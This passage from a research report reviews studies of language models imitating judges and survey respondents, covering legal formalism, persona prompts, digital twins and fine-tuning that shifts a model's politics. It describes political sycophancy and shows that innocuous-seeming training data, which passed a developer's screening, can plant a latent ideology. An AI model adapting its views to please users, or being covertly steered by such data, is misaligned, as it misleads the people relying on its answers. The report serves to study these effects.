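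But when Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to adopt each of those philosophies in turn, it affirmed every time. As a legal realist, it discussed the social and practical effects of the decision, then used them to defend the precedent. It could describe a judge who departs from the law, but when told to be one, it changed only its explanation. Nobody can check its predictions for Fuller's judges, who are fictional, but the predictions are at least sensible. Asking about judges in general did not help, perhaps because the question gave the model no particular judge to reason about. Someone building a stand-in for Dolan should try both asking the model how she would vote and telling it to be her, since the answers may differ.

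Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. It followed precedent more closely than before, and for the first time the defendant's character had a measurable effect. They interpret this as making the model more like the judges. But unless their description contains an error, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, while the judges agreed less often. Finally, they asked GPT-4o to imagine itself as a subject in a social science experiment, which did not change the original results.

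### Later models and a more ordinary case

Posner and Saran repeated the war-crimes experiment with newer models and different amounts of randomness. In twelve of fourteen repetitions, the model was closer to the students than to the judges. That summary is a little misleading for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model they tested, because it was evidently much more rigid than either group. It was 58 to 60 points from the judges and 33 from the students, while a machine that always followed the precedent would be about 58 from the judges and 35 from the students. Gemini 3 Pro was also much further from the judges than GPT-4o had been.

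Both exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At the higher randomness setting, it responded to sympathy and came within 7 points of the judges. At the lower setting, it did not respond to sympathy and reacted to the precedent backwards. Because the resemblance disappears with a small change of setting, it is weak evidence that the model judges as people do, especially since the judges' own pattern may partly be an accident of the sample.

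Meta's Llama 4 Scout also favoured the sympathetic defendant, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, at one setting, favoured the unsympathetic one. Posner and Saran suggest that newer models noticed subtle cues because they could read the full documents, whereas the summaries given to GPT-4o might have left those cues out. That explanation doesn't fit their account of the materials very well, because the details about the defendant's character appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o had in full.

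Critics objected that a war-crimes appeal is nothing like a judge's normal work. In response, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a car-accident case from an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In the case, a passenger was severely injured, and a court put her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law, as the materials describe it, caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

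Some judges were asked to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others were asked to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived. The accident always happened in one of the two states and the pair always lived in the other, so the two tests gave opposite answers. The materials also made either the driver or the passenger more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

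The judges gave the expected answer 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave it in all 200 runs. Sympathy had no measurable effect on the judges or on any model. But the judges seemed to dislike the cap on compensation. The law called for it in 46 per cent of their cases, and 31 per cent of them applied it. Posner and Saran think some may have found it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation, though the sample is too small to be sure. Two judges under the Wyoming rule openly invoked a public policy exception to avoid the cap.

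Other departures look like plain mistakes. Of the 26 judges under the South Dakota standard who gave the unexpected answer, 14 were mistaken about where the pair had lived, usually because they counted the driver's move after the accident. Posner and Saran also doubt that the standard has only one right answer. If they are right, some of these judges were using discretion that the law gave them. A vote to avoid the cap could therefore reflect a moral conviction, a misreading or a legitimate difference of opinion, and one vote from each judge isn't enough to tell which.

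Older models were less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer 92 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 90 per cent, OpenAI's o4-mini 79 per cent, Llama 4 Maverick 75 per cent, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50 per cent each. GPT-4o and both Llama models tended to avoid the cap, as the judges did. Neither experiment includes a model released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the move towards strict formalism has continued.

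A broader comparison suggests that the models struggle to balance the law against justice. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with short invented cases and about 50,000 decisions. People weighed the rule against the justice of the individual case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. Prompting the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalistic, but they remained far more rigid than people. This was still a slightly better result than Posner and Saran had with GPT-4o.

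This result is awkward for Dolan, because she gives much weight to hardship only in tenancy cases. Instructing the model to follow the law would remove her sympathy for tenants, and instructing it to do justice would probably make it lenient towards everybody. In Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, Katz describes related experiments on contract disputes, which are closer to Dolan's subject. People sometimes gave up their rights and even shared the loss when the other side faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct, so a model like it would favour the landlord by default.

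### The average judge as a standard

Models can also look better than judges if the standard is the judges' average sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

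There is a respectable argument for this standard. Suppose that a case has one correct sentence, $T$, which nobody knows, and that the judges' sentences have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The judges' average squared error is then

$$(\mu - T)^2 + \sigma^2$$

A machine that always gives the sentence $\mu$ has an error of $(\mu - T)^2$. It does better than the judges whatever the correct sentence is, because its error includes their shared bias but not their disagreement. A machine that gives a sentence near $\mu$ will usually do better too, but it can do worse if its sentence is on one side of $\mu$ and the correct sentence is far to the other side.

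The argument treats all of $\sigma^2$ as error, including the judges' outlooks and personal commitments as well as their moods and slips. Suppose five judges would sentence the same offender to 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 years. The average sentence is 7 years, and the judges differ from it by 1.6 years on average. A model that always says 8 is one year away, so it counts as more accurate than the judges. But it is wrong by four years as a stand-in for the judge who would say 4, perhaps because of a lasting conviction about young offenders. If the model learnt that conviction and answered 4, its accuracy score would get worse.

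Low variation and closeness to the average are therefore reasons to suspect that a model has not captured a particular judge. They can still be good qualities in a sentencing tool if most of the disagreement among judges is noise.

### Where the formalism comes from

Posner and Saran's main explanation is that models learn the legal profession's official account of itself. Most text about judging, including opinions and many textbooks, describes judges as finding the rule and applying it. Chief Justice John Roberts, for example, compared judges to umpires, who apply the rules and don't make them. Legal realists have also written a lot, but Posner and Saran think the conventional account outweighs their work.

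GPT-4o's performance as a realist fits this well, since it used the realist's vocabulary but reached the formalist's result. The damages cap offers some further support. Several models shared the judges' apparent dislike of caps, but the effect of sympathy for a remorseful defendant mostly did not appear. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps and published their objections, so a model could learn that attitude by reading, whereas a judge's sympathy leaves no trace in her opinion. If this is right, models will learn the convictions that professionals publish but not those that they, like Dolan, keep to themselves.

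But the training text can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o could say what judges moved by morality or policy would do, so it had learnt something about legal realism but didn't act on it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no bias against the cap, though they were presumably trained on much the same law as earlier models. Posner and Saran suggest that developers' safeguards may also enforce respect for the law. When they asked GPT-4o to decide a case unethically, it lectured them before complying and added disclaimers to its opinion. Training later models to reason step by step could have a similar effect, since it rewards finding the one correct answer. Comparing the same model before and after its developers' later training could help separate these causes.

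Many readers of the war-crimes study preferred a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o was the better judge. Posner and Saran reply that it decided like the law students, so anyone who takes this view must also think that students judge better than professionals. That reply is weaker than they make it sound. Someone could accept that students apply an unfamiliar doctrine more carefully in a one-hour exercise without wanting them on the bench. Three of 31 judges voted against their own reasons, and 14 misjudged where two people lived, so part of the gap between judges and models is human error. (Whether good judging requires departures from the law is a further question.)

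However, models also make errors of their own. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, found that the order of the evidence affected GPT-4o's legal judgements and, to a smaller extent, those of the later GPT-5.2. Changing the prompt did not reliably remove the effect. Whether the model is a better judge than Dolan or has merely absorbed a civics lesson hardly matters if it is meant to stand in for her, because in either case it will rule for the landlord where she would not.

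### Models' own quirks

A model can depart from human judges in ways that have nothing to do with formalism. GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent in the car-accident experiment because it always applied the law of the state where the pair lived, not because it was guessing. That matched the expected answer every time under the South Dakota standard and never under the Wyoming rule. Nobody had asked the model for a view on where people's legal rights come from, but if a person repeatedly voted this way against clear instructions, an observer would suspect a private conviction on the subject.

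Models can differ widely on moral questions. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. Some legal thinkers see nothing wrong with this because they regard a contract as a choice between performing and paying, while others see it as breaking a promise. They found that, on identical facts, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time. All the models correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so arithmetic errors do not explain the disagreement.

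Giving the models a professional role did not consistently make their recommendations more alike. An instruction to act as the client's attorney made Claude Opus 4.1 recommend breach 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 percentage points less often. GPT-5 recommended breach 100 per cent of the time with or without the instruction. A prompt that makes one model act more like a lawyer may therefore make another act less like one, so any persona prompt needs testing on the model that will use it.

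Models agree much more when a question has a right answer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Practising lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time and models 88 per cent, and different models repeatedly gave the same answer. The models were almost always right when the parties had chosen a commercially normal term, but only about 60 per cent of the time when the choice was idiosyncratic. That is still better than any group of people managed. Arbel and Hoffman attribute about a third of the models' success to the wording of the particular contract, so models can find clues to an unusual choice in the surrounding text, which is mildly encouraging for stand-ins. But they rely more on what is usual, and a commitment like Dolan's is unusual by definition.

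Models that grade work in place of professionals bring their own standards to it, as the professionals do. In *Evaluative Fingerprints*, Nasser (2026) had nine models score 120 items three times each. Agreement between the models was 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but each model was fairly consistent with itself. A program given only the scores identified the model 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing, and it could tell GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.2 almost without error. Nasser concludes that each model has its own stable standard of quality, and that averaging their scores gives a verdict that reflects no single model's standard. The same objection applies to the average of 123 judges.

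Models released in 2026 have such leanings too. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* compared how four of them and a panel of human experts rated simulated counselling sessions. All four models were more generous than the experts on two measures. On the others, the models differed from one another. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 was close to the panel on two measures where Claude Fable 5 gave higher scores. Averaged over all the measures, Gemini 3.5 Flash was furthest from the experts' ratings, with a gap of 1.21 points, and GPT-5.5 was next at 1.04. The two Claude models came closer, with gaps of 0.76 points for Fable 5 and 0.60 for Opus 4.8.

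This kind of consistency is weak evidence that a model's standards are sound. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found two widely used evaluator models that repeated their own verdicts very reliably but strongly favoured answers because of their position in the list. If a stand-in for Dolan gives consistent answers in tenancy cases, its builder still has to check whether the consistency comes from her record or from the underlying model.

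### Why repeated runs are not a bench of judges

GPT-4o affirmed Horvat's conviction in 20 of 25 runs when the precedent favoured reversal. This split does not represent disagreement among 25 judges, because repeated runs of one model differ only by chance. In the equation that Lauderdale and colleagues use for survey answers, only the occasion term varies between runs. The ideology and personal terms belong to the model and stay fixed.

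A human judge who reverses Horvat's conviction is probably a little more likely than her colleagues to be lenient in the next appeal, because she brings the same outlook and values to it. But if a model reverses the conviction in one run, it is no more likely to be lenient in the next appeal than if it had affirmed the conviction, because nothing carries over between runs.

Posner and Saran labelled each run with a seed, a number meant to fix the model's random choices so that the run can be repeated. When they later repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds, 24 outcomes changed. That is 76 per cent agreement, no better than the roughly 80 per cent at which two unrelated runs on the same version would agree, given the affirmance rates in the table. The seeds therefore didn't make the runs distinct from one another in any repeatable way. Posner and Saran use repeated runs only to measure a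 model's average response and how stable it is.

More randomness would not help. A developer could raise the randomness setting until the runs disagreed as often as real judges do, and the totals might then match, but the simulated judges would differ only by chance. A panel of different models would have lasting differences, as Nasser's results show, but these come from how companies built the models, and there is no reason to expect any of the models to decide cases like a conservative who sides with tenants.

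## Describing the person in the prompt

Rerunning an unmodified model will never make it answer like a conservative who sides with tenants, so the obvious next step is to describe her in the prompt. A builder writes information about a person into a persona prompt, then asks the model new questions. The information can be a list of attributes such as age and income, the person's answers to earlier questions, or an interview transcript. Researchers often call the result a *digital twin* when it imitates one real individual.

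A description in a prompt can fairly easily give a model a general outlook. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a total of 200,000 invented descriptions of people and asked for responses to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social scale. Adding an explicit right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. Left-libertarian labels were less reliable. They moved the largest models as intended, but three of the four smallest models moved the wrong way on economics. Even without a label, a description's subject matter was associated with predictable political shifts. A prompt can therefore probably make a model vote like a conservative judge. The study could not test whether a prompt can make a model vote like Ellen Dolan, because its descriptions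 were invented and there were no real person's answers to compare with the model's.

### Fourteen thousand people and their imitations

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) based each synthetic respondent on one of 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They described each participant with 31 attributes: the person's country; nine facts about their circumstances, such as age, education and health; and their answers to 21 questions about values, such as how much it was like them to follow rules or care for nature. They told the model that it was role-playing a consumer with these attributes, a wording borrowed from market research, and then asked it one of 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and climate change. They sent each question separately, so the model had no access to its earlier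 answers. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

To find out how strongly the description determined the answers, Suchecki and Florès fitted a regression that predicted answers from the 31 attributes, once for the real people and once for each model. The share of a group's own variance that this regression predicts is its $R^2$. Because the models' answers varied by different amounts from people's, they put everything on one human scale:

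$$\text{explained variance} = R^2 \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{group's answers})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{people's answers})}$$

Averaged over the 15 questions, the variation that the attributes predicted was 0.192 for people, 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. The attributes therefore accounted for about two to three times as much variation in the imitations as in the people. The variation they could not predict was 0.808 for people, but only 0.255 for Gemini and 0.147 for GPT-5-mini.

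This is *over-determination*, the tendency of a model's answers to follow a described profile more closely than the answers of real people with that profile do. It was most extreme on whether children should learn obedience, where explained variance was about 1.22 for both models and 0.23 for people. A figure above 1 means that the descriptions alone produce more variation in the models' answers than people's answers show in total. Random error in survey answers makes people look less predictable than they are, but it can't account for the gap. Suchecki and Florès calculate that, to explain the gap, error would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer. In the American survey that Lauderdale and colleagues analysed, instability made up less than half.

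The models followed the descriptions closely, but their answers did not closely match those of the people described. For each question, the researchers correlated the model's answers with those of the matched people. A model would score 1 if it ranked everyone correctly and 0 if it ranked them at random. Gemini scored 0.28 and GPT-5-mini 0.26, while a regression using the same 31 attributes scored 0.44. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other respondents' answers, but its score shows that the descriptions contained information the models did not use well.

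The models seem to have relied too much on attributes that sounded like the question. On whether government should reduce income differences, a person's belief in equal treatment accounted for 67 per cent of what the attributes could predict about GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14 per cent of what they could predict about people's own answers. Country was the best predictor of people's answers. A value that sounds relevant may be a poor guide to a particular opinion, much as Dolan's respect for contracts is a poor guide to her votes on leases.

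The models were better at imitating a typical person. Suchecki and Florès estimated the average answer for people with each profile, then correlated the models' and real people's answers with it. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini, 0.55 for GPT-5-mini and 0.44 for the real people. A model can therefore reproduce broad differences between groups but give a user rather little information about any one member.

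Their last main measure concerns how answers to different questions go together. The *participation ratio* estimates how many separate patterns are needed to describe people's answers to all 15 questions. If $\lambda_k$ is the variation along the $k$-th pattern, the ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

This number would be 15 if no two questions were correlated and 1 if all the answers rose and fell together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The models therefore left about half as much room for unexpected combinations of views, and Dolan is hard to imitate because of such a combination.

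Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, suggest why this might happen. Suppose a share $p_i$ of a group holds opinion $i$, and a model that knows only a person's group gives that opinion with probability $q_i$. The model matches the person's opinion with probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$. This is at most the largest $p_i$, which the model reaches by always giving the group's most common opinion. If 70 per cent of conservative judges side with the landlord, a model that maximises its accuracy will predict that every conservative judge does. The same rule exaggerates differences between groups. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another agree with a statement, always giving the majority answer turns a gap of 20 points into one of 100.

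That fits the pattern well, but the argument doesn't apply to all of a model's training. Pretraining rewards a model for giving each continuation its true probability, so a perfectly pretrained model would reproduce the 70–30 split. The pressure towards the most common answer more likely comes from later training that rewards correct or preferred answers, or from settings that always select the most probable words. Smith (2026) found the same pattern in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report for the Pew Research Center. Synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups, and on some questions nearly all of them gave the same answer. In a companion piece, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) adds that the errors were especially bad for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

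### Why asking again does not help

Repeated runs with the same description differ only by chance, so they do not represent different people. Suchecki and Florès measured this variation by putting all 15 questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 descriptions. On the human scale, the variance between runs was 0.098, about 12 per cent of the 0.808 variance among real people that the attributes left unexplained.

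Making those differences larger would not solve the problem. Write $x_i$ for the description of person $i$, $\nu_i$ for her stable views that the description does not predict, and $\varepsilon_i$ for chance. Her answer and the model's answer on run $r$ are then

$$\text{person: } f(x_i) + \nu_i + \varepsilon_i \qquad\qquad \text{model: } m(x_i) + e_{ir}$$

The model's random term $e_{ir}$ is unrelated to $\nu_i$, because the model received no information about $\nu_i$, so extra randomness would give the unusual answers to the wrong people. GPT-5-mini's answers had 0.615 of the human variance. By a rough calculation from the averages, adding enough random variation to bring this up to 1 would multiply the model's correlation with the matched person by $\sqrt{0.615}$, lowering it from 0.26 to about 0.20. Averaging many runs would instead remove the randomness, but would raise the correlation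 only to about 0.29.

Taking information away doesn't make the model's answers more varied either. For each question, Suchecki and Florès withheld the three attributes that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers. About half of the explained variation disappeared, but the answers became less varied, and the share going to the most common option rose from 45 to 55 per cent. The model also relied more on the attributes that remained. In an earlier test that removed only the most important attribute, the second most important took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. So if a builder leaves tenancy out of Dolan's description, the model will probably infer an answer from her conservatism rather than treat the matter as open.

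### What richer information adds

Thirty-one attributes are not much to go on, and none of them was an opinion on the subjects in question. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) has the best evidence that a fuller description helps. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants also answered survey questions, took a personality test and played economic games for real money, then repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, the researchers removed the questions they were testing, gave Claude Opus 5.5 various parts of the remaining material, and asked it to answer as each participant.

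Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, mostly about personality, thinking ability and economic preferences, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for their main results. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article. The table shows what each kind of information added. Closeness is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the scale, and the correlation is across people.

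| Information in the prompt | Closeness, Peng and colleagues | Correlation, Peng and colleagues | Same survey answer, Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 | – |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 | 60.4% |
| Answers to other questions | 0.748 | 0.20 | 69.3% |
| Interview | – | – | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers | – | – | 72.8% |
| *Person's own answer two weeks later* | – | – | 79.5% |

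In the megastudy, including hundreds of a person's answers in the prompt brought predictions almost no closer to the person's actual responses than demographic facts alone, but it raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20. Correlation can rise without the predictions getting closer. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic prompt might predict 3 for both, and a fuller one might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, but the fuller prompt puts the two people in the right order. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of twins built from demographics alone than to the people's own answers.

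The two studies look further apart than they are because their headline figures have different baselines. A closeness of 0.748 is less impressive than it looks, because random answers score 0.629. In Park and colleagues' survey, always giving the most popular answer was right 59.3 per cent of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Only the 20 points in between reflect knowledge of the individual. Demographic facts covered about a twentieth of that gap, and the interview and survey together covered two-thirds, which is still an impressive result.

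Researchers also calculate correlations in two ways. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the interview study compared each person with her simulation across many questions, whereas they compared many people with their simulations on each question. Nearly everyone approves of honesty more than of theft, so a simulation that gave the same average answers for everyone could correlate well with each person across questions without showing how people differ. Someone who wants to know how Dolan differs from other judges needs the comparison across people.

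But this doesn't explain everything, because Park and colleagues also found that a simulation given their fullest prompt matched the individual 73 per cent of the time, and matched a simulation given no personal information 64 per cent of the time. A simulation given only demographic facts matched the one with no personal information more often than it matched the individual. The studies have no model in common, so model strength may explain some of the difference between their results. Peng and colleagues did try newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version they tested had a correlation above 0.23.

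A likelier explanation is how closely the information in the prompt related to the questions. In the interview study, survey attitudes were predicted from other attitudes in the same survey and from a conversation about the person's life and opinions. The interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. The megastudy's questions were about unfamiliar situations, on which a personality test has little bearing. If this explanation is right, ten of Dolan's tenancy opinions would be more useful for predicting Dolan's decision in the next tenancy appeal than a hundred sentencing opinions.

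Rich information reduced the problem but did not remove it. Under demographic prompts, the correlation between simulated attitudes and ideology had an average strength of 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the participants. With the interview and survey, it fell to 0.38, still about 50% stronger than among the participants. This remaining gap matters more for Dolan than the overall accuracy does. It also shows that over-determination is not limited to small models such as GPT-5-mini.

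The economic games are a second warning. Simulations built from interviews and surveys predicted what people did with real money no better than demographic ones, and tracked differences between individuals slightly less well. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when something is at stake. In an interview, Dolan might well describe herself as a judge who simply applies the lease and the statute. (Several of the researchers, including Park, founded or hold shares in companies that build simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected its data before those companies existed.)

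### When a conviction conflicts with a label

Dolan's case is harder than the average survey question because her conviction conflicts with her outlook. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing such a conflict. The researchers showed 13 models short news items about policy disputes and asked for an opinion on each. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine American political groups, some included a left- or right-leaning statement by the user, and some included both. Three models, two of them also among the 13, scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers measured how far the score shifted from that of the response to the news item alone.

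When a prompt contained both a group and an opinion, almost every model moved towards the opinion. But when a user from a group called Committed Conservatives expressed a left-leaning view, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8, towards the user's group and away from the stated opinion.

These two cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Kimi K2.5 also tended to move against a user's opinion when it knew nothing about the user's group, so part of its shift may have been disagreement with the opinion. GPT-OSS-120B was one of the two models that helped score their own responses. The scorers also agreed less when a prompt contained both kinds of information. Fu and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes of the shifts.

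More importantly, the models were giving their own commentary to someone with a given background, not imitating that person. The study is about *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adapt its views to please the user. A right-leaning reply to a left-leaning conservative could mean that the model had overlooked her opinion, predicted what she would like to read, or presented the other side. Only the first would clearly be a mistake if the model were standing in for her. The researchers also gave five models a political character, but that character had no conviction at odds with its group. The results therefore show that a label can outweigh a plainly stated opinion, but not how often this would happen when a model imitates someone.

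Their comparison between models is more useful to a builder. Across the 13 models, those that moved more in response to a group label tended to move less in response to a stated opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. A model that responds well to stated opinions may therefore still be vulnerable to labels, or the reverse, so a builder would have to test her chosen model on both. She could also replace the word "conservative" with a list of Dolan's votes, although a capable model would probably infer the label anyway.

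### What a stated commitment settles

The simplest remedy is to write the conviction into the prompt: "Judge Dolan votes conservatively on most matters but sides with tenants against landlords." In the equation above, this moves her view of tenants from the unobserved term $\nu_i$ into the model's input, $x_i$. This should work in an ordinary eviction appeal, because the models that Suchecki and Florès tested gave great weight to whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question, and no attribute could be closer than her view of tenants. The same tendency made the models exaggerate, so the stand-in might also vote for tenants whose cases Dolan would find hopeless.

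To describe Dolan's commitment in the prompt, the builder must first know about it. Dolan has never mentioned it in an opinion, so the builder would have to find it in her votes or persuade her to talk about it. Even then, the description covers only the cases its author had in mind. Suppose a woman rents a house, lets two of its rooms to lodgers and wants one of them out. She is both a tenant and a landlord, so the description supports either side. In another appeal, a retired bus driver needs the flat below his own for his disabled daughter, and the tenant who refuses to leave is a dentist with a second home. The description gives an answer in this case, but Dolan might decide differently.

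If the prompt mentioned the eviction in Dolan's childhood, the model might conclude that she cares about families losing their homes, and so vote against the dentist and for a homeowner facing foreclosure. But Dolan rules for the bank in foreclosures, so the explanation would make the stand-in less accurate there even if it helped with the dentist. The builder could add sentences about foreclosures, lodgers and second homes, but she would need to know already how Dolan votes in each kind of case, so the stand-in would be repeating what it was told rather than predicting Dolan's votes.

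Including Dolan's past tenancy votes in the prompt would help if those cases resemble the new one. If they all concern families in rented flats, they are little guide to how she would vote on a man who owns his mobile home but rents the land under it, and whose landlord wants the land back. The model will still return a vote, which may come from her sympathy for tenants or from her respect for property. A reader who sees only a well-argued opinion cannot tell that the description of Dolan gave no guidance on the case.

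## Training a model to hold a consistent ideology

Fine-tuning might work better than a persona prompt on cases that nobody described, because a model trained to hold a conservative outlook could apply it to them. A stand-in for Ellen Dolan needs such an outlook for most of its votes. Its builder won't start with a neutral model, though, because models already express political positions.

### How consistent models are to begin with

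Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put 46 policy questions from a US election survey to 41 models, told each to answer as a voter, and compared the answers with those of 60,000 real voters. They measured inconsistency in two ways. One was to count each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and take the variance of a respondent's answers. If a share $p$ of the answers is conservative, the variance is

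$$4p(1-p)$$

which is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who divides her answers evenly. It averaged 0.60 for the models and 0.61 for strong partisans, and the median voter scored 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means breaking ranks on eight or nine of the 46 questions, and 0.79 means doing so on twelve or thirteen.

The other measure is the margin of error in a statistical model's estimate of each respondent's position on a left–right scale. The model is similar to the ideal-point model for judges. Aldahoul and colleagues treat a smaller error as a sign of inconsistency, because the survey questions separate people best in the middle of the scale. Someone who gives conservative answers throughout could be anywhere on the far right, so their margin of error is larger. On this measure, the models covered roughly the same range as the voters.

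Both measures depend only on how many conservative answers a respondent gives, although the statistical model gives some questions more weight. Neither can distinguish a centrist, who accepts mild conservative proposals and rejects strong ones, from someone with extreme views on both sides. They would also fail to detect a commitment like Dolan's. A conservative who departed from the conservative answer on only two questions, both about tenants, would have a variance of 0.17 and look like a very pure ideologue.

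Breaking the answers down by topic is more informative. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that models often look moderate overall because their strong liberal and conservative positions cancel out. But their figures suggest that the strong positions are mostly liberal. About half of the models' positions on particular topics were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, while only about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

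The models' consistency also disappeared on Supreme Court cases, where they matched the usual votes of Republican and Democratic appointees about equally often, giving a median variance of 0.99. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling from the text of a case which outcome is conservative. If so, a model standing in for a judge could have a consistent ideology in surveys and still show almost no political pattern in its votes on appeals about defective notice.

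Some of the consistency comes from training that had no stated political aim. For three model families, the researchers compared the pretrained model with the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions. The pretrained versions were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. The instruction-trained versions were about as consistent as strong partisans, and all three had moved left.

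### Two hundred answers about economics

Training a model on one political subject can also change its answers on other subjects, an effect called *spread* in this report. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 1,000 questions on each of six topics, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on one topic at a time. They removed training questions that touched on the other topics. Even so, training on right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 strongly right-leaning on science, and as few as 100 examples could shift a model's views across topics.

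Those training answers were deliberately partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) asked whether ordinary professional writing would have the same effect. They had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions in three ways (right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced), using dry academic prose that avoided parties, politicians and culture-war topics. On the best tax base, for example, an economist could defend either the right-leaning answer, which focused on the economic damage from taxing capital, or the left-leaning one, which focused on the concentration of capital among the rich. The researchers checked every answer, and all the datasets passed OpenAI's screening for harmful training data. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

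To measure the results, they asked each model questions on other subjects and had an unmodified GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). Each model answered every question several times. If $A$ is the fine-tuned model's average score on a question and $B$ is the original model's, then

$$\text{shift} = A - B$$

and a negative shift is a move to the right. *Breadth* is the range of subjects, all absent from the training data, on which the average shift is reliably different from zero.

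The economics models shifted on all ten main subjects tested. The table shows five of those subjects and the results for two models that Graham and colleagues trained on musical taste. The averages for the music models are calculated from their results for each subject.

| Subject | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Right-coded music | Left-coded music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
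| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 | −0.31 | +0.13 |
| Health | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 | −0.18 | +0.14 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 | +0.12 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 | −0.20 | +0.11 |
| *Average of ten subjects* | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.22 | +0.15 |

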